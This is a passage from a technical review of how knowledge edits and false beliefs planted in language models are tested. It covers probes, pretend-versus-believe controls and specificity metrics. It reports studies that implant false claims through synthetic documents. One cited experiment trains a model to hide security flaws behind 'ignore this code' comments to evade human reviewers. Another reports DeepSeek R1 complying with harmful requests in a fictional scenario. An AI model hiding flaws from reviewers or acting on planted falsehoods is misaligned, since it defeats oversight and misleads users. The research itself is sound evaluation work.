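For a more exact test, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right degree of belief in each consequence of an edit. It contains 100,000 true facts, with subjects and relations taken from Wikidata. Some properties depend on others, so a person's school, for example, affects their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from this world, including some with "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false", and trained an 83-million-parameter language model on them from scratch.

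The ideal reasoner is a statistical model that counts the same sentences. An edit counts as new evidence, worth either 1,000 sentences or the smallest number that makes the new claim at least 95% probable. To find how likely a person is to have an occupation, the reasoner adds up over all schools:

*P*(occupation) = Σ *P*(occupation | school) × *P*(school).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the people from school A are architects, but only 10% of those from school B. If the reasoner is 95% sure that Arthur Green went to A and otherwise assumes B, the probability that he is an architect is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.765. An edit that makes B 95% likely lowers this probability to 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.135. A language model that learned about the new school but still gave "architect" a probability of 76.5% would be 63 percentage points too high.

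Hase and colleagues edited their model with LoRA. The table covers the edits that change the ideal reasoner's answer about a dependent fact.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal answer, edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with the ideal answer, dependent fact | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Average error in probability, dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Agreement with the ideal answer, dependent fact about another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 |
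| Inconsistency between a claim and "the claim is true" or "false" | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Inconsistency between a claim and its negation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

A model that kept all its old answers would score close to zero here, because the right answer changes in all of these cases. The drop from 0.97 to 0.01 therefore need not mean that the edit did severe damage. The edited model learned the new school and probably left most of the occupations unchanged. This edit would look excellent by the usual measures, with perfect edit success and no harm to other subjects.

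The last two rows separate two failures that Liu and colleagues couldn't tell apart because they had no baseline. The model was already poor at negation before editing, and editing made almost no difference. It was also already poor at judging claims true or false, but editing made it clearly worse at this.

The ideal reasoner is ideal only in the artificial world, where each sentence about Green's occupation is a fresh draw from the distribution for his school. Its formula for his occupation can therefore leave out what the training sentences stated directly about that occupation. Someone who had read many real reports that Green was an architect would have good reason to keep believing them after learning that he had attended a different school, so a language model that does the same with real facts is not necessarily failing to update.

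Hase and colleagues also tested only one editing method on one small model, and they say that a larger model might do better. Nobody can calculate the same standard for Llama or any other model trained on ordinary text, because that would require knowing how every fact in the text depends on the others.

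## Does the model believe the claim or play along with it?

Questions about a claim's consequences can show that a model has learned only a link between words, but a model that is playing along can often answer them too. In RippleEdits, a prompt beginning with "Imagine that" gave Prince a new brother, and LLaMA worked out most of the consequences, but this doesn't show that it believed the brother existed.

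### Giving the test to a model that pretends

Researchers can check whether a belief test detects pretending by giving it to a model that is pretending. They tell the unedited model that the claim is false, instruct it to answer as though the claim were true, and ask the test questions. If the model passes, a pass on this test isn't evidence of belief.

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth:

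odds of belief after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass | belief) / *P*(pass | pretending),

where the odds compare belief with pretending. Suppose 90% of believing models pass. If 30% of pretending models also pass, a pass triples the odds of belief. If every pretending model passes, a pass slightly lowers them. The control estimates the bottom of the fraction.

Many editing studies test prompting as a rival way to insert the claim, so they count a high score as a success for prompting. If the prompted model served as a false-positive control instead, the same score would count against the test. *How Can You Tell If You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, an Alignment Forum post, makes this point about Wang and colleagues, who compared synthetic document finetuning with a prompt that stated the false claim.

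### Honey that spoils

The post's author repeated part of that work with the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content (the sugar helps preserve it). Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 10,000 documents that mention the claim, and the author trained Llama 3.3 70B on them for three passes. Claude also wrote 50 questions for each of the four formats used by Wang and colleagues. The unedited model scored close to 0% on nearly all of them.

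The author then tried to get the same answers from the unedited model using only a system prompt, which is text the model reads before the user's question. Some versions added worked examples, each with a false statement in the system prompt and an answer that went along with it.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the documents | 60%, 48%, 78% and 52%, apparently for MCQ Knowledge, MCQ Distinguish, Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish |
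| Prompt that states the claim | Low on everything except MCQ Knowledge |
| The same, with ten examples based on common misconceptions | Much better on Open-Ended Belief, little change on MCQ Distinguish |
| The same, with ten examples based on obvious falsehoods | Better than the fine-tuned model on all four formats |
| Instruction to pretend that the "false fact" is true | 100% on all four formats |

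The misconceptions included the idea that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which a model might repeat by mistake. Nobody would sincerely claim that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, so examples like this make it clear that the model should play along. The author then explicitly instructed the model to play along, and it got a perfect score.

For this claim, none of the four formats can distinguish belief from pretending, not even Generative Distinguish, supposedly the most stringent. The comparison also shows that a control can be too weak. The prompt that merely stated the claim scored low on three formats, so a researcher who tested no other prompt would have wrongly concluded that those formats detect pretending.

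The post raises a good objection to its own argument. Adding hormones to the sample can make a pregnancy test give a false positive, but that is little reason to distrust the test in normal use. Similarly, most models answer a plain question with what they believe, and nobody told the fine-tuned model to pretend.

This defence works for an unedited model. It is weaker when researchers use the test to develop an editing method, because they keep whichever versions score highest, and a method might score well by teaching the model to play along. Models sometimes take an implausible claim stated flatly as a cue for role-play, and 10,000 documents about spoiled honey might conceivably act as a similar cue.

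Whether the model believes the claim matters more for some uses of an edit than for others. Wang and colleagues told a model to hide security flaws in code, and also trained it on the claim that human reviewers skip any code below a comment saying to ignore it. The model sometimes wrote such comments, which would expose its attempt to hide flaws, even though its Generative Distinguish score for the claim was near 0. This test only required the model to act on the claim, and stating the claim in the system prompt also worked.

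### A claim too harmful to play along with

The post proposes testing whether a model acts on the claim when doing so conflicts with another of its goals. Developers train models to avoid harming users, so a model that is only pretending to believe the claim might stop when acting on it would hurt a user.

The author chose the false claim that bleach is an effective sports drink and trained Llama 3.3 70B on another 10,000 documents. The test questions came from imaginary users who clearly intended to drink undiluted bleach. The danger had to be obvious because Llama would keep up the pretence if the user mentioned diluting the bleach.

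No version of the model scored high. The highest score, 20%, came from the model told to pretend, although the fine-tuned model had been expected to score high and the others low.

The post considers three explanations. It may be that no model could score high on this test, though the author doubts this because Llama readily recommends Gatorade, which it does believe is a sports drink. Synthetic documents may not produce real beliefs. The author's main guess is that there was too little training for such a strange claim.

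A commenter on the post supported the last explanation by pointing out that the fine-tuned model had also scored very low on Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish, so it had probably not learned the claim well. The author had used Qwen to write the documents after having trouble with Claude, and the commenter suspected that some of these documents never stated the claim clearly or later contradicted it.

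The experiment included a model that pretended to believe the claim but none that clearly believed it, so it can't be used to estimate the numerator in Bayes' rule. Gatorade is an imperfect substitute because Llama has not learned that Gatorade is dangerous to drink, as it has with bleach. A model could believe that bleach replaces lost salts and still advise against drinking it because it is poisonous.

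The commenter suggested a claim that is harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with something else. For example, if a model believed that uranium is lighter than air, it might say it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. The documents needn't mention anything dangerous, so a model is unlikely to refuse to write them.

The remedy also assumes that models won't cause harm while role-playing, and the post gives a counterexample. The author gave DeepSeek's R1 a scenario written for Claude, in which the model has a reason to comply with harmful requests. R1 complied, even when the prompt marked the scenario as fiction and R1 acknowledged this in its reasoning.

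### Offering the old answer beside the new one

A test can show that an edit failed even if a model that only pretends to believe the claim would pass it. Gu and colleagues used a multiple-choice test this way in an April 2026 study. They put 1,000 zsRE questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, recorded its original answers, and edited it with AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit to give the reference answers instead. For example, the unedited model answered "Aubert" when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit inserted "John Russell Hind".

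The edited model then had to choose between its old answer and the inserted one, using its own knowledge. Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model gives the inserted answer when writing freely but doesn't choose it in this test. They also ran the test with short passages that supported one of the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave or chose the inserted answer.

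| Model | Writes it freely | Chooses it, no passage | Chooses it after a passage for the old answer | Chooses it after a passage for the inserted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 |

RLEdit raised the share of inserted answers by 54 points when the model wrote freely, but by only 8 points when it had to choose. If both columns cover the same questions, surface compliance accounts for at least 30.6% of them (72.5 − 41.9). AlphaEdit raised the share by 46 points even when the model had to choose.

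The small gains for RLEdit and UltraEdit may be noise. In a separate check on the unedited model, swapping the order of the two answers lowered the share choosing the reference answer only from 40.7% to 38.4%. But adding an "uncertain" option raised it to about 50%, even though an extra option should, if anything, lower it. Across set-ups, the unedited model's score ranged from 34% to 51%. That variation is too small to explain AlphaEdit's gain. Gu and colleagues also write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fell below the unedited model, but the figures above do not show this.

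One of the study's screening steps is also doubtful. The researchers had the model write passages supporting its own answer, showed it those passages, and kept the question if it gave the same answer again. They took this as the sign of a "firm belief", but a model may repeat an answer because it has just read it. When the unedited model was later offered the reference answer as an option, it abandoned many of these firm beliefs.

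The passages had a much larger effect than most of the edits. After reading a short passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the inserted one only 5.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile memory. But the unedited model also gave up its own answers readily, choosing the reference answer 88.5% of the time after reading a passage that supported it. Someone can hold a belief and still change it in response to evidence. To call an inserted belief fragile, a researcher has to show that it gives way more easily than the model's existing beliefs do under equally strong evidence.

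Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts to the reference answers, then to contrary answers, then back again, with 1,000 edits in each round. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the reference answers 79.4% of the time after the first round and 56.8% after the third. They attribute the drop to traces of the conflicting edits. General damage from 3,000 edits could also cause it, and they report that AlphaEdit's scores on general benchmarks fell steadily as edits accumulated. Replacing the contrary edits with 1,000 edits to unrelated facts would help separate the two explanations.

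AlphaEdit's high score in this test doesn't show that its edits produce belief, because the honey study's pretending model also chose the false answer every time the true one was available.

### Using the claim in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues used a much wider range of tests in October 2025. They inserted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods.

For prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, then kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the false world into single sentences and rewrote each one as a change from one object to another. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 documents about the claim mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

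If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, the belief should affect more than its answers to questions about cakes. Slocum and colleagues tested this in three ways and had Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether each response better fit the false claim or the true one.

| Test | Example for the cake claim |
|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Describe the safety rules about temperature in a commercial bakery |
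| Rough numerical estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out |

Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, though less well with egregious claims, while AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Training on the false law of gravity even affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. High scores for events after the training cutoff are weaker evidence that the edit worked, because the unedited model already leaned towards the false versions.

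That failure is weak evidence about the short facts that AlphaEdit was built for. The model's internal state at the end of the subject triggers the edit, and that state also reflects the preceding words. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough, but doesn't say which amendment. Naming the state, year and topic would identify it, but AlphaEdit then partly attaches the edit to those extra words. Slocum and colleagues also tried giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each sentence, which didn't reliably help. They show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to insert a long story, but not how deeply it can change a single fact such as Darrieux's mother tongue.

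### Challenging the claim

Both successful methods made the model use the claims, so Slocum and colleagues next tried to talk it out of them. They told the model that it had learned something false in its recent training and that it should answer from first principles, according to what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

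The prompted model often abandoned the claim under this pressure. The model trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes cited supporting details from the false story to try to persuade Claude. Egregious claims were the main exception. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The prompted model passed the tests on related tasks but gave up the claim when challenged. Challenges can therefore detect a shallow belief that those tests apparently can't, at least when the belief comes from a persuasive prompt.

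Longer reasoning made little difference to the claims inserted with documents. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on six claims, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes. They tried four ways of encouraging longer and more critical reasoning, and none consistently weakened the claims. The model changed its position on a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. After about 1,200 tokens it only repeated itself, so the experiment can't show what a model would conclude if it used the extra reasoning better. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained models to question what they already believe.

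### Do the challenges expose an instruction to pretend?

A persuasive prompt tries to convince the model that a claim is true, whereas an instruction to pretend implies that the claim is false. When challenged, a model might give up a claim it found unconvincing but continue pretending if told to. The persuasively prompted model's giving up the claim therefore doesn't show whether the challenges can detect pretending.

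Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model believes a claim or plays along with it. When they told a model to pretend that the false story was true, it did well on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish. Its scores fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The model trained on documents kept its claims, so they conclude that it wasn't simply pretending.

The honey study found the opposite with a similar challenge. Its pretending model scored nearly 100% when the prompt also warned that the model's recent training had taught it something false, and 100% when the prompt stated the true fact.

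Both studies used Llama 3.3 70B for their main experiments, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference in results. The wording of the challenge may explain it. Slocum and colleagues ask what the model "actually" believes, which directly cancels an instruction to pretend. A warning about false training doesn't cancel that instruction, so a model that is playing along could continue to do so. The studies also used different claims, and the honey study inserted a single sentence where Slocum and colleagues used several paragraphs. Running both challenges on both sets of claims would show which difference matters.

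Even the favourable result has a limitation. A prompted model told both to pretend and to say what it believes may simply follow the more specific instruction. The fine-tuned model has no instruction to pretend, so the challenge has nothing to override. If training on documents had taught it to play along by habit, it might continue even when firmly told to stop.

The better control is therefore a model trained to pretend. Slocum and colleagues came close to this in another experiment. They trained a model on conversations whose system prompt said that the claims were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the system prompt for the test, the model no longer asserted the claims, so the pretence apparently depended on the instruction.

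By contrast, the model still accepted all but the egregious claims when each training document only opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. So training can insert a claim even when the text labels it false, as long as the model isn't also learning to play a role. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary synthetic documents don't work by teaching the model to pretend.

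But none of these models pretended without an instruction, so the challenges were never tried on one that did. A researcher could build one by training a model to assert the claim in normal conversation and defend it when challenged, but to give the true answer after a password. That answer would confirm that the model still knew the truth. Any test that this model passes without the password can't distinguish belief from a trained pretence. The model would probably pass most tests of behaviour, because it could learn whatever behaviour counts as passing.

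### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is meant to avoid this problem by using the model's activations instead of its answers. Wang and colleagues built theirs for Claude 3.5 Haiku with the method described earlier, subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. They used a middle layer and 200 contrast pairs about Spanish and English words. One pair might contain the statements that "gato" means "cat" and that "gato" means "dog". The two statements have nearly the same topic and structure, so these mostly cancel in the subtraction, leaving a direction that separates true from false. The probe was also about 95% accurate on statements about cities and comparisons of numbers, so it wasn't limited to Spanish vocabulary.

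A made-up example with two activations instead of thousands shows the arithmetic. Suppose the true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 1). The direction is

*w* = (4, 2) − (2, 1) = (2, 1).

The point halfway between the averages is (3, 1.5), and its score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1.5 = 7.5. A statement that scores above 7.5 counts as true. If "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" has activations of (2.2, 1.4) before the edit, it scores 5.8 and counts as false. If the edit moves it to (3.6, 1.6), it scores 8.8 and counts as true.

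To apply the probe, Wang and colleagues turned each MCQ Distinguish question into two statements, one with the true answer and one with the inserted answer. Slocum and colleagues did the same with a probe fitted by logistic regression to separate true statements from false ones. They counted a success only if the probe called the inserted statement true and the original one false. A probe that labeled each statement at random would succeed a quarter of the time.

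By this measure, most claims inserted with synthetic documents register as true, but egregious ones do not. Wang and colleagues also found that the probes generally favoured the inserted claims.

### Controls for a truth probe

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| The same statements in the unedited model | Whether the claim already read as true |
| Known true and false statements in the edited model | Whether the edit shifted or blurred all the readings |
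| True claims inserted with the same kind of documents | Whether the probe detects the documents instead of falsehood |
| The unedited model told to pretend | Whether the probe reads what the model believes or what the current text treats as true |

In the example, the probe's score for the Darrieux statement rose from 5.8 to 8.8. If known falsehoods, such as the statement that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*, also rose to about 8 after the edit, the probe would no longer be reliable, and the 8.8 would be little evidence that the model believes the claim. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports narrower gaps after training, so this could happen, and a probe that was 95% accurate before the edit needs another check afterwards.

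Slocum and colleagues' standard probe did not pass any test like the pretending control. It classified most claims inserted with a persuasive prompt as true, even though the prompted model gave up many of them when challenged. The model may have believed those claims until it was challenged. Or the probe may detect what the model is treating as true in the current text, in which case it would also classify a claim as true when the model was only pretending to believe it. Running the probe on a model that had been told outright that the claim was false would help to decide between these explanations.

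Slocum and colleagues' stricter experiment uses what they call adversarial probes. They inserted 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 true facts that needed no inserting. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Unlike a standard probe, this one is trained on inserted falsehoods labelled as false, so it can learn any feature that distinguishes them from true claims. The inserted true claims stop it from simply treating anything from a synthetic document as false.

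The probe still identified most of the inserted falsehoods, including those inserted with synthetic documents. It missed all the events after the training cutoff and three of the five before it. When Slocum and colleagues left out the inserted true claims, the probe identified more of the events before the cutoff, which suggests that it was then partly detecting the documents.

Success with after-cutoff events does not establish the deepest kind of belief, because the model's training data did not include what really happened, so there was no knowledge of the truth for a probe to detect. The result for before-cutoff events is more impressive because the training data probably included the true version.

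### What a probe cannot show

A probe that separates inserted falsehoods from other facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their adversarial probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. Their synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did. The probe may have picked up this surprised tone, which doesn't imply disbelief.

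If the probes fail to separate them, that doesn't prove the model believes the claim either. These probes look for a single direction in one layer and are trained on only 59 subjects. The model might represent doubt about the claim in another layer or in a more complicated pattern. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it answers. A researcher could test that by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the answers change.

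Wang and colleagues suggest a more demanding test: training the edited model itself to tell inserted falsehoods from true beliefs. A researcher might insert 100 false and 100 true claims, train the model to label half of each set as true or false, and test it on the rest. If the model retains knowledge of the truth, the training rewards using it, and the model should label well over half of the remaining claims correctly. The password model, which was trained to pretend, should take the same test. If the test fails to expose that model, its failure to expose the edited model is very weak evidence that the edited model believes the false claims.

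## What else did the edit change?

Researchers who test for belief by asking a model about the inserted claim also have to test control facts, which the edit should not change. If the model's answers about those facts change too, that affects how to interpret its new answer about the claim. Suppose an edited model answers "English" for Danielle Darrieux 90% of the time, up from 20%. If it also answers "English" for other French speakers 65% of the time, up from 5%, then 60 of the 70 points may come from a general shift towards "English", with only 10 specific to her.

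### Four kinds of control

| Control | Example | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Another fact about the same subject | What was Darrieux's profession? | The edit overwrote more about her than her language |
| The same fact about a similar subject | What was Montesquieu's native language? | The model now favours "English" for French speakers in general |
| An unrelated fact | Who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*? | The edit disturbed weights that other facts depend on |
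| A general ability | An arithmetic word problem | The edit damaged the model's reasoning or writing |

Facts about the edited subject need the most care, because some of them ought to change. The review *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) gives the example of an edit that makes Lionel Messi a basketball player. This edit should leave his nationality the same but should probably change the trophies he has won.

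*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) reports that editing methods mostly left other facts about the subject intact in GPT-J. In RippleEdits, by contrast, LLaMA correctly answered only about a fifth of questions about such facts after ROME edits. The two studies used different models and tests, so it is hard to say which result is typical.

### Mentioning the edited fact first

CounterFact tests each neighbour prompt by itself. In 2023, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* showed that this misses errors that appear when the edited subject is mentioned before the prompt. After a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, GPT-2 Medium completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the text had just mentioned the Louvre.

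CounterFact+ was built to test for this by putting the edited statement before each neighbour question. The model reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is" and should still favour "French". The table gives the percentage of neighbour questions on which the model ranked the true answer above the inserted one. The results are now of historical interest because they come from single edits to models released in 2019 and 2021.

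| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 78 | 52 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| Unedited GPT-J | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

Unedited GPT-J also loses 20 points, probably because the added sentence puts the word "English" just before the question. Compared with the unedited model on the same test, ROME lowers GPT-J's score by 4 points on CounterFact and 30 on CounterFact+, MEMIT by 1 and 23, and constrained fine-tuning by 4 and 9. MEMIT therefore does the least damage on CounterFact and constrained fine-tuning the least on CounterFact+, though constrained fine-tuning is much worse at applying an edit to reworded questions.

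The added sentence contains both Darrieux's name and the word "English", and the scores don't show which one causes the failure. A researcher could test each separately, using one sentence that mentions Darrieux but no language and another that gives English as someone else's mother tongue.

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, measuring how much an edit changed attention to earlier words. When the edited fact was placed before a neighbour question, this change had a correlation of 0.49 with the probability of the inserted answer. Changes in attention to the last token of the subject's name, where locate-then-edit methods act, predicted failures better than changes elsewhere.

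*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT edits work through this excess attention. In that study, a sparse mask trained on a small set of edits could recover the original answers to facts outside that set. If this is right, the edits left much of the old knowledge in place, and a failure on CounterFact+ is evidence about both the inserted answer and side effects.

### Changes that a two-way comparison misses

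The neighbour score compares only two answers. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "French" for Montesquieu from 70% to 45%, raises "English" from 10% to 40%, and lowers everything else from 20% to 15%. "French" is still ahead of "English", so the model passes before and after. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in the whole distribution:

KL = Σ *P*(*w*) log(*P*(*w*) / *P*\*(*w*)),

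where *P* is the unedited model's probability for a token *w*, *P*\* is the edited model's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If we treat "everything else" as one token and use natural logarithms, this gives

0.70 log(0.70/0.45) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.40) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.15) = 0.23.

The result is 0 only if nothing changed.

KL divergence compares each edited model with the unedited model on the same prompt, including the added sentence. On GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for ROME, eleven times for MEMIT and 1.6 times for constrained fine-tuning.

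The absolute values don't seem to follow the formula. ROME's divergence on CounterFact+ is 0.000018. A divergence that small would limit the change in the average gap between the probabilities of the true and inserted answers to less than one percentage point, but the gap changed by 23 points. The software probably averaged the terms for the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of adding them, which wouldn't affect the ratios.

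### Answers the model never gave

Many specificity scores compare the edited model's answers with fixed answers from the dataset. One zsRE control question, which Pohl and colleagues reprint, is about the age of the actress who plays Phyllis on a soap opera, and the expected answer is "age 44". A model that gives another age after the edit may well have given the same age before the edit.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026) measured how common this problem is. The researchers asked unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 control questions from each of two datasets and used GPT-5 nano to judge whether its answers agreed with the answer key. They then scored the same unedited model in the usual ways.

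| Control questions | Share of dataset (%) | Exact answer (%) | Usual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agrees with the key | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 |
| zsRE, model disagrees | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact, model agrees with the key | 51 | 35.7 | 97.6 |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49 | 0.0 | 81.2 |

For zsRE, the usual score is the share of the expected answer's tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing. This score is only 3 points higher on questions the model knows the answer to than on those it doesn't. If an edit destroyed all of this knowledge, so that both groups scored the same as the unknown questions, the score for the whole dataset would fall only from 38.6 to 37.6, which a reader would probably take for excellent specificity.

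The usual score for CounterFact is how often the model rates the expected answer above the inserted one. This score depends more on the model's knowledge, but it is still 81.2% on facts the model apparently gets wrong.

### Agreement with the truth or with the unedited model

A researcher could instead compare the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, which can reverse the conclusion. For example, a test might cover ten people, six of whom grew up speaking English and four French. The unedited model answers "French" for nine of them and "English" for one English speaker. After an edit to the mother tongue of someone outside this group, the model answers "English" for all ten. The number of correct answers rises from five to six, even though the edit changed nine answers.

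| | Right answers | Answers that match the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Edited model | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The edit made the model's answers more accurate, but it also changed nearly all the answers it should have left alone. Comparing the edited model with the unedited one shows whether the edit stayed within its scope. A developer who cares about correct answers also needs to check them against the truth, though the improvement here came from a general shift in the answers and would disappear in a group with more French speakers.

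The January 2026 study found the same kind of reversal after a single batch of 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column shows how often the edited and unedited models ranked the same token first after a control question.

| Editor | Edit success (%) | Score against fixed answers (%) | Same first token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
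| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7 | 48.0 | 13.8 |
| RLEdit | 71.0 | 36.7 | 1.65 |

AdaEdit has the best score against fixed answers but changed the first token on six questions out of seven. RLEdit seems to have cost the model only 2 points, even though its first token almost never matches the unedited model's. (RLEdit's designers meant it for edits made one after another, so a single large batch may not suit it.)

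Current papers define specificity in two ways. On zsRE, *MetaKE* (2026) requires the edited model to give the unedited model's top answer, but *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) requires the dataset's answer, so their specificity scores are not comparable.

The two definitions agree, apart from differences in wording, if the unedited model answers every control fact correctly. A study can therefore use those facts for its main score and separately report how many initially wrong answers changed and whether they became right.

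### What a comparison of distributions gains and loses

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* recommends comparing the two models' probabilities for the next token after each control question. Besides KL divergence, the researchers propose a measure that is easier to read:

top-*k* overlap = (number of tokens in both models' top *k*) / *k*.

If four of the unedited model's five most probable tokens are still in the top five after the edit, the top-5 overlap is 0.8.

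These measures don't require reference answers, and they detect changes that are missed when outputs are scored against fixed answers. MEMIT has a setting that penalises changes to other facts. When the researchers weakened this penalty 10,000-fold on CounterFact, top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1%, but the usual score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%.

They also ranked ten editing methods on both datasets and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On Llama, τ was 0.97 for top-1 overlap, compared with 0.28 and −0.09 for two scores against fixed answers. The advantage was smaller on GPT-2 XL, where τ for top-1 overlap was 0.47.

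MEMIT's penalty is meant to limit changes inside the model, so almost any measure of change should follow it. The researchers treat the close match between their measures and the penalty as support for the measures, but the match shows only that the measures are sensitive, not that the changes they detect matter.

The comparison uses only the first token of the answer, so a change in wording can count as a change even when the fact is the same. For example, a chat model may begin with "The actor was" before the edit and go straight to "Hugo Weaving" afterwards. Thousands of edits with short answers might well teach a model to answer briefly, which would also help explain why scores against fixed answers rose on zsRE. CounterFact's unfinished sentences leave less room for such changes in style. After MEMIT edits, the first token stayed the same on 76.8% of CounterFact questions, compared with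 46.0% on zsRE.

The measures also count a corrected mistake as a change like any other, and they give a perfect score to an edit that does nothing. WISE kept the same first token on 97.7% of CounterFact controls, but its edit success was only 18.0%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model. A specificity score is therefore hard to interpret without the edit success.

### General abilities

After editing, a model can give the same answers as before on a few hundred control facts and still get worse at arithmetic. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made CounterFact edits one after another and tested the models on general benchmarks. The table gives Llama2-7B's accuracy on MMLU. PMET is a locate-then-edit method related to MEMIT.

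| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND | Knowledge Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | – | 0.0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 0.0 |

The zeros mean that the model no longer produced usable answers, since a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing. Li and colleagues report that badly damaged models returned empty strings or random characters. The broken models in Anand's study stayed near 25% on MMLU, perhaps because the scoring method was different. Some safety scores even improved after 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attribute to the damage.

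PMET and MEND look safe here but may not be safe for other models. PMET reduced Mistral-7B's scores to zero within 20 edits. Li and colleagues set out to measure general abilities, not edit success, so the stable scores don't show that the thousand edits worked.

MEMIT's results after 100 edits suggest that editing harms some abilities more than others, although the paper concludes that it harms them about equally. The MMLU score fell by only 3% of its original value, while the score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell by almost a third, from 14.4% to 9.9%. In one of the paper's examples, the unedited model correctly worked out that a program had 366 downloads. After 50 MEMIT edits it answered 306, and after 100 it answered 126.

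The no-edit row also shows a problem with the comparison between base and chat models. A single ROME edit appears to lower Llama2-7B-chat's GSM8K score from 20.3% to 15.3%, a surprisingly large drop. But the base model also scores 15.3% after one edit, and the two models' ROME scores stay within 0.3 points of each other on all four benchmarks from 1 to 100 edits. Perhaps Li and colleagues ran the base model both times. If so, these rows can't support their finding that chat models withstand editing better. The Mistral results do support it, since the chat version kept 77% of its MMLU score after 50 ROME edits and the base version kept 62%.

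### The number of edits and the choice of test

Pohl and colleagues varied how many edits GPT-J received at once. The table gives accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, scored by searching the generated text, for batches of 1, 64 and 2,048 edits. The last column gives LAMBADA accuracy after 2,048 edits. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Editor | 1 edit | 64 edits | 2,048 edits | LAMBADA |
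|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 68.3 |
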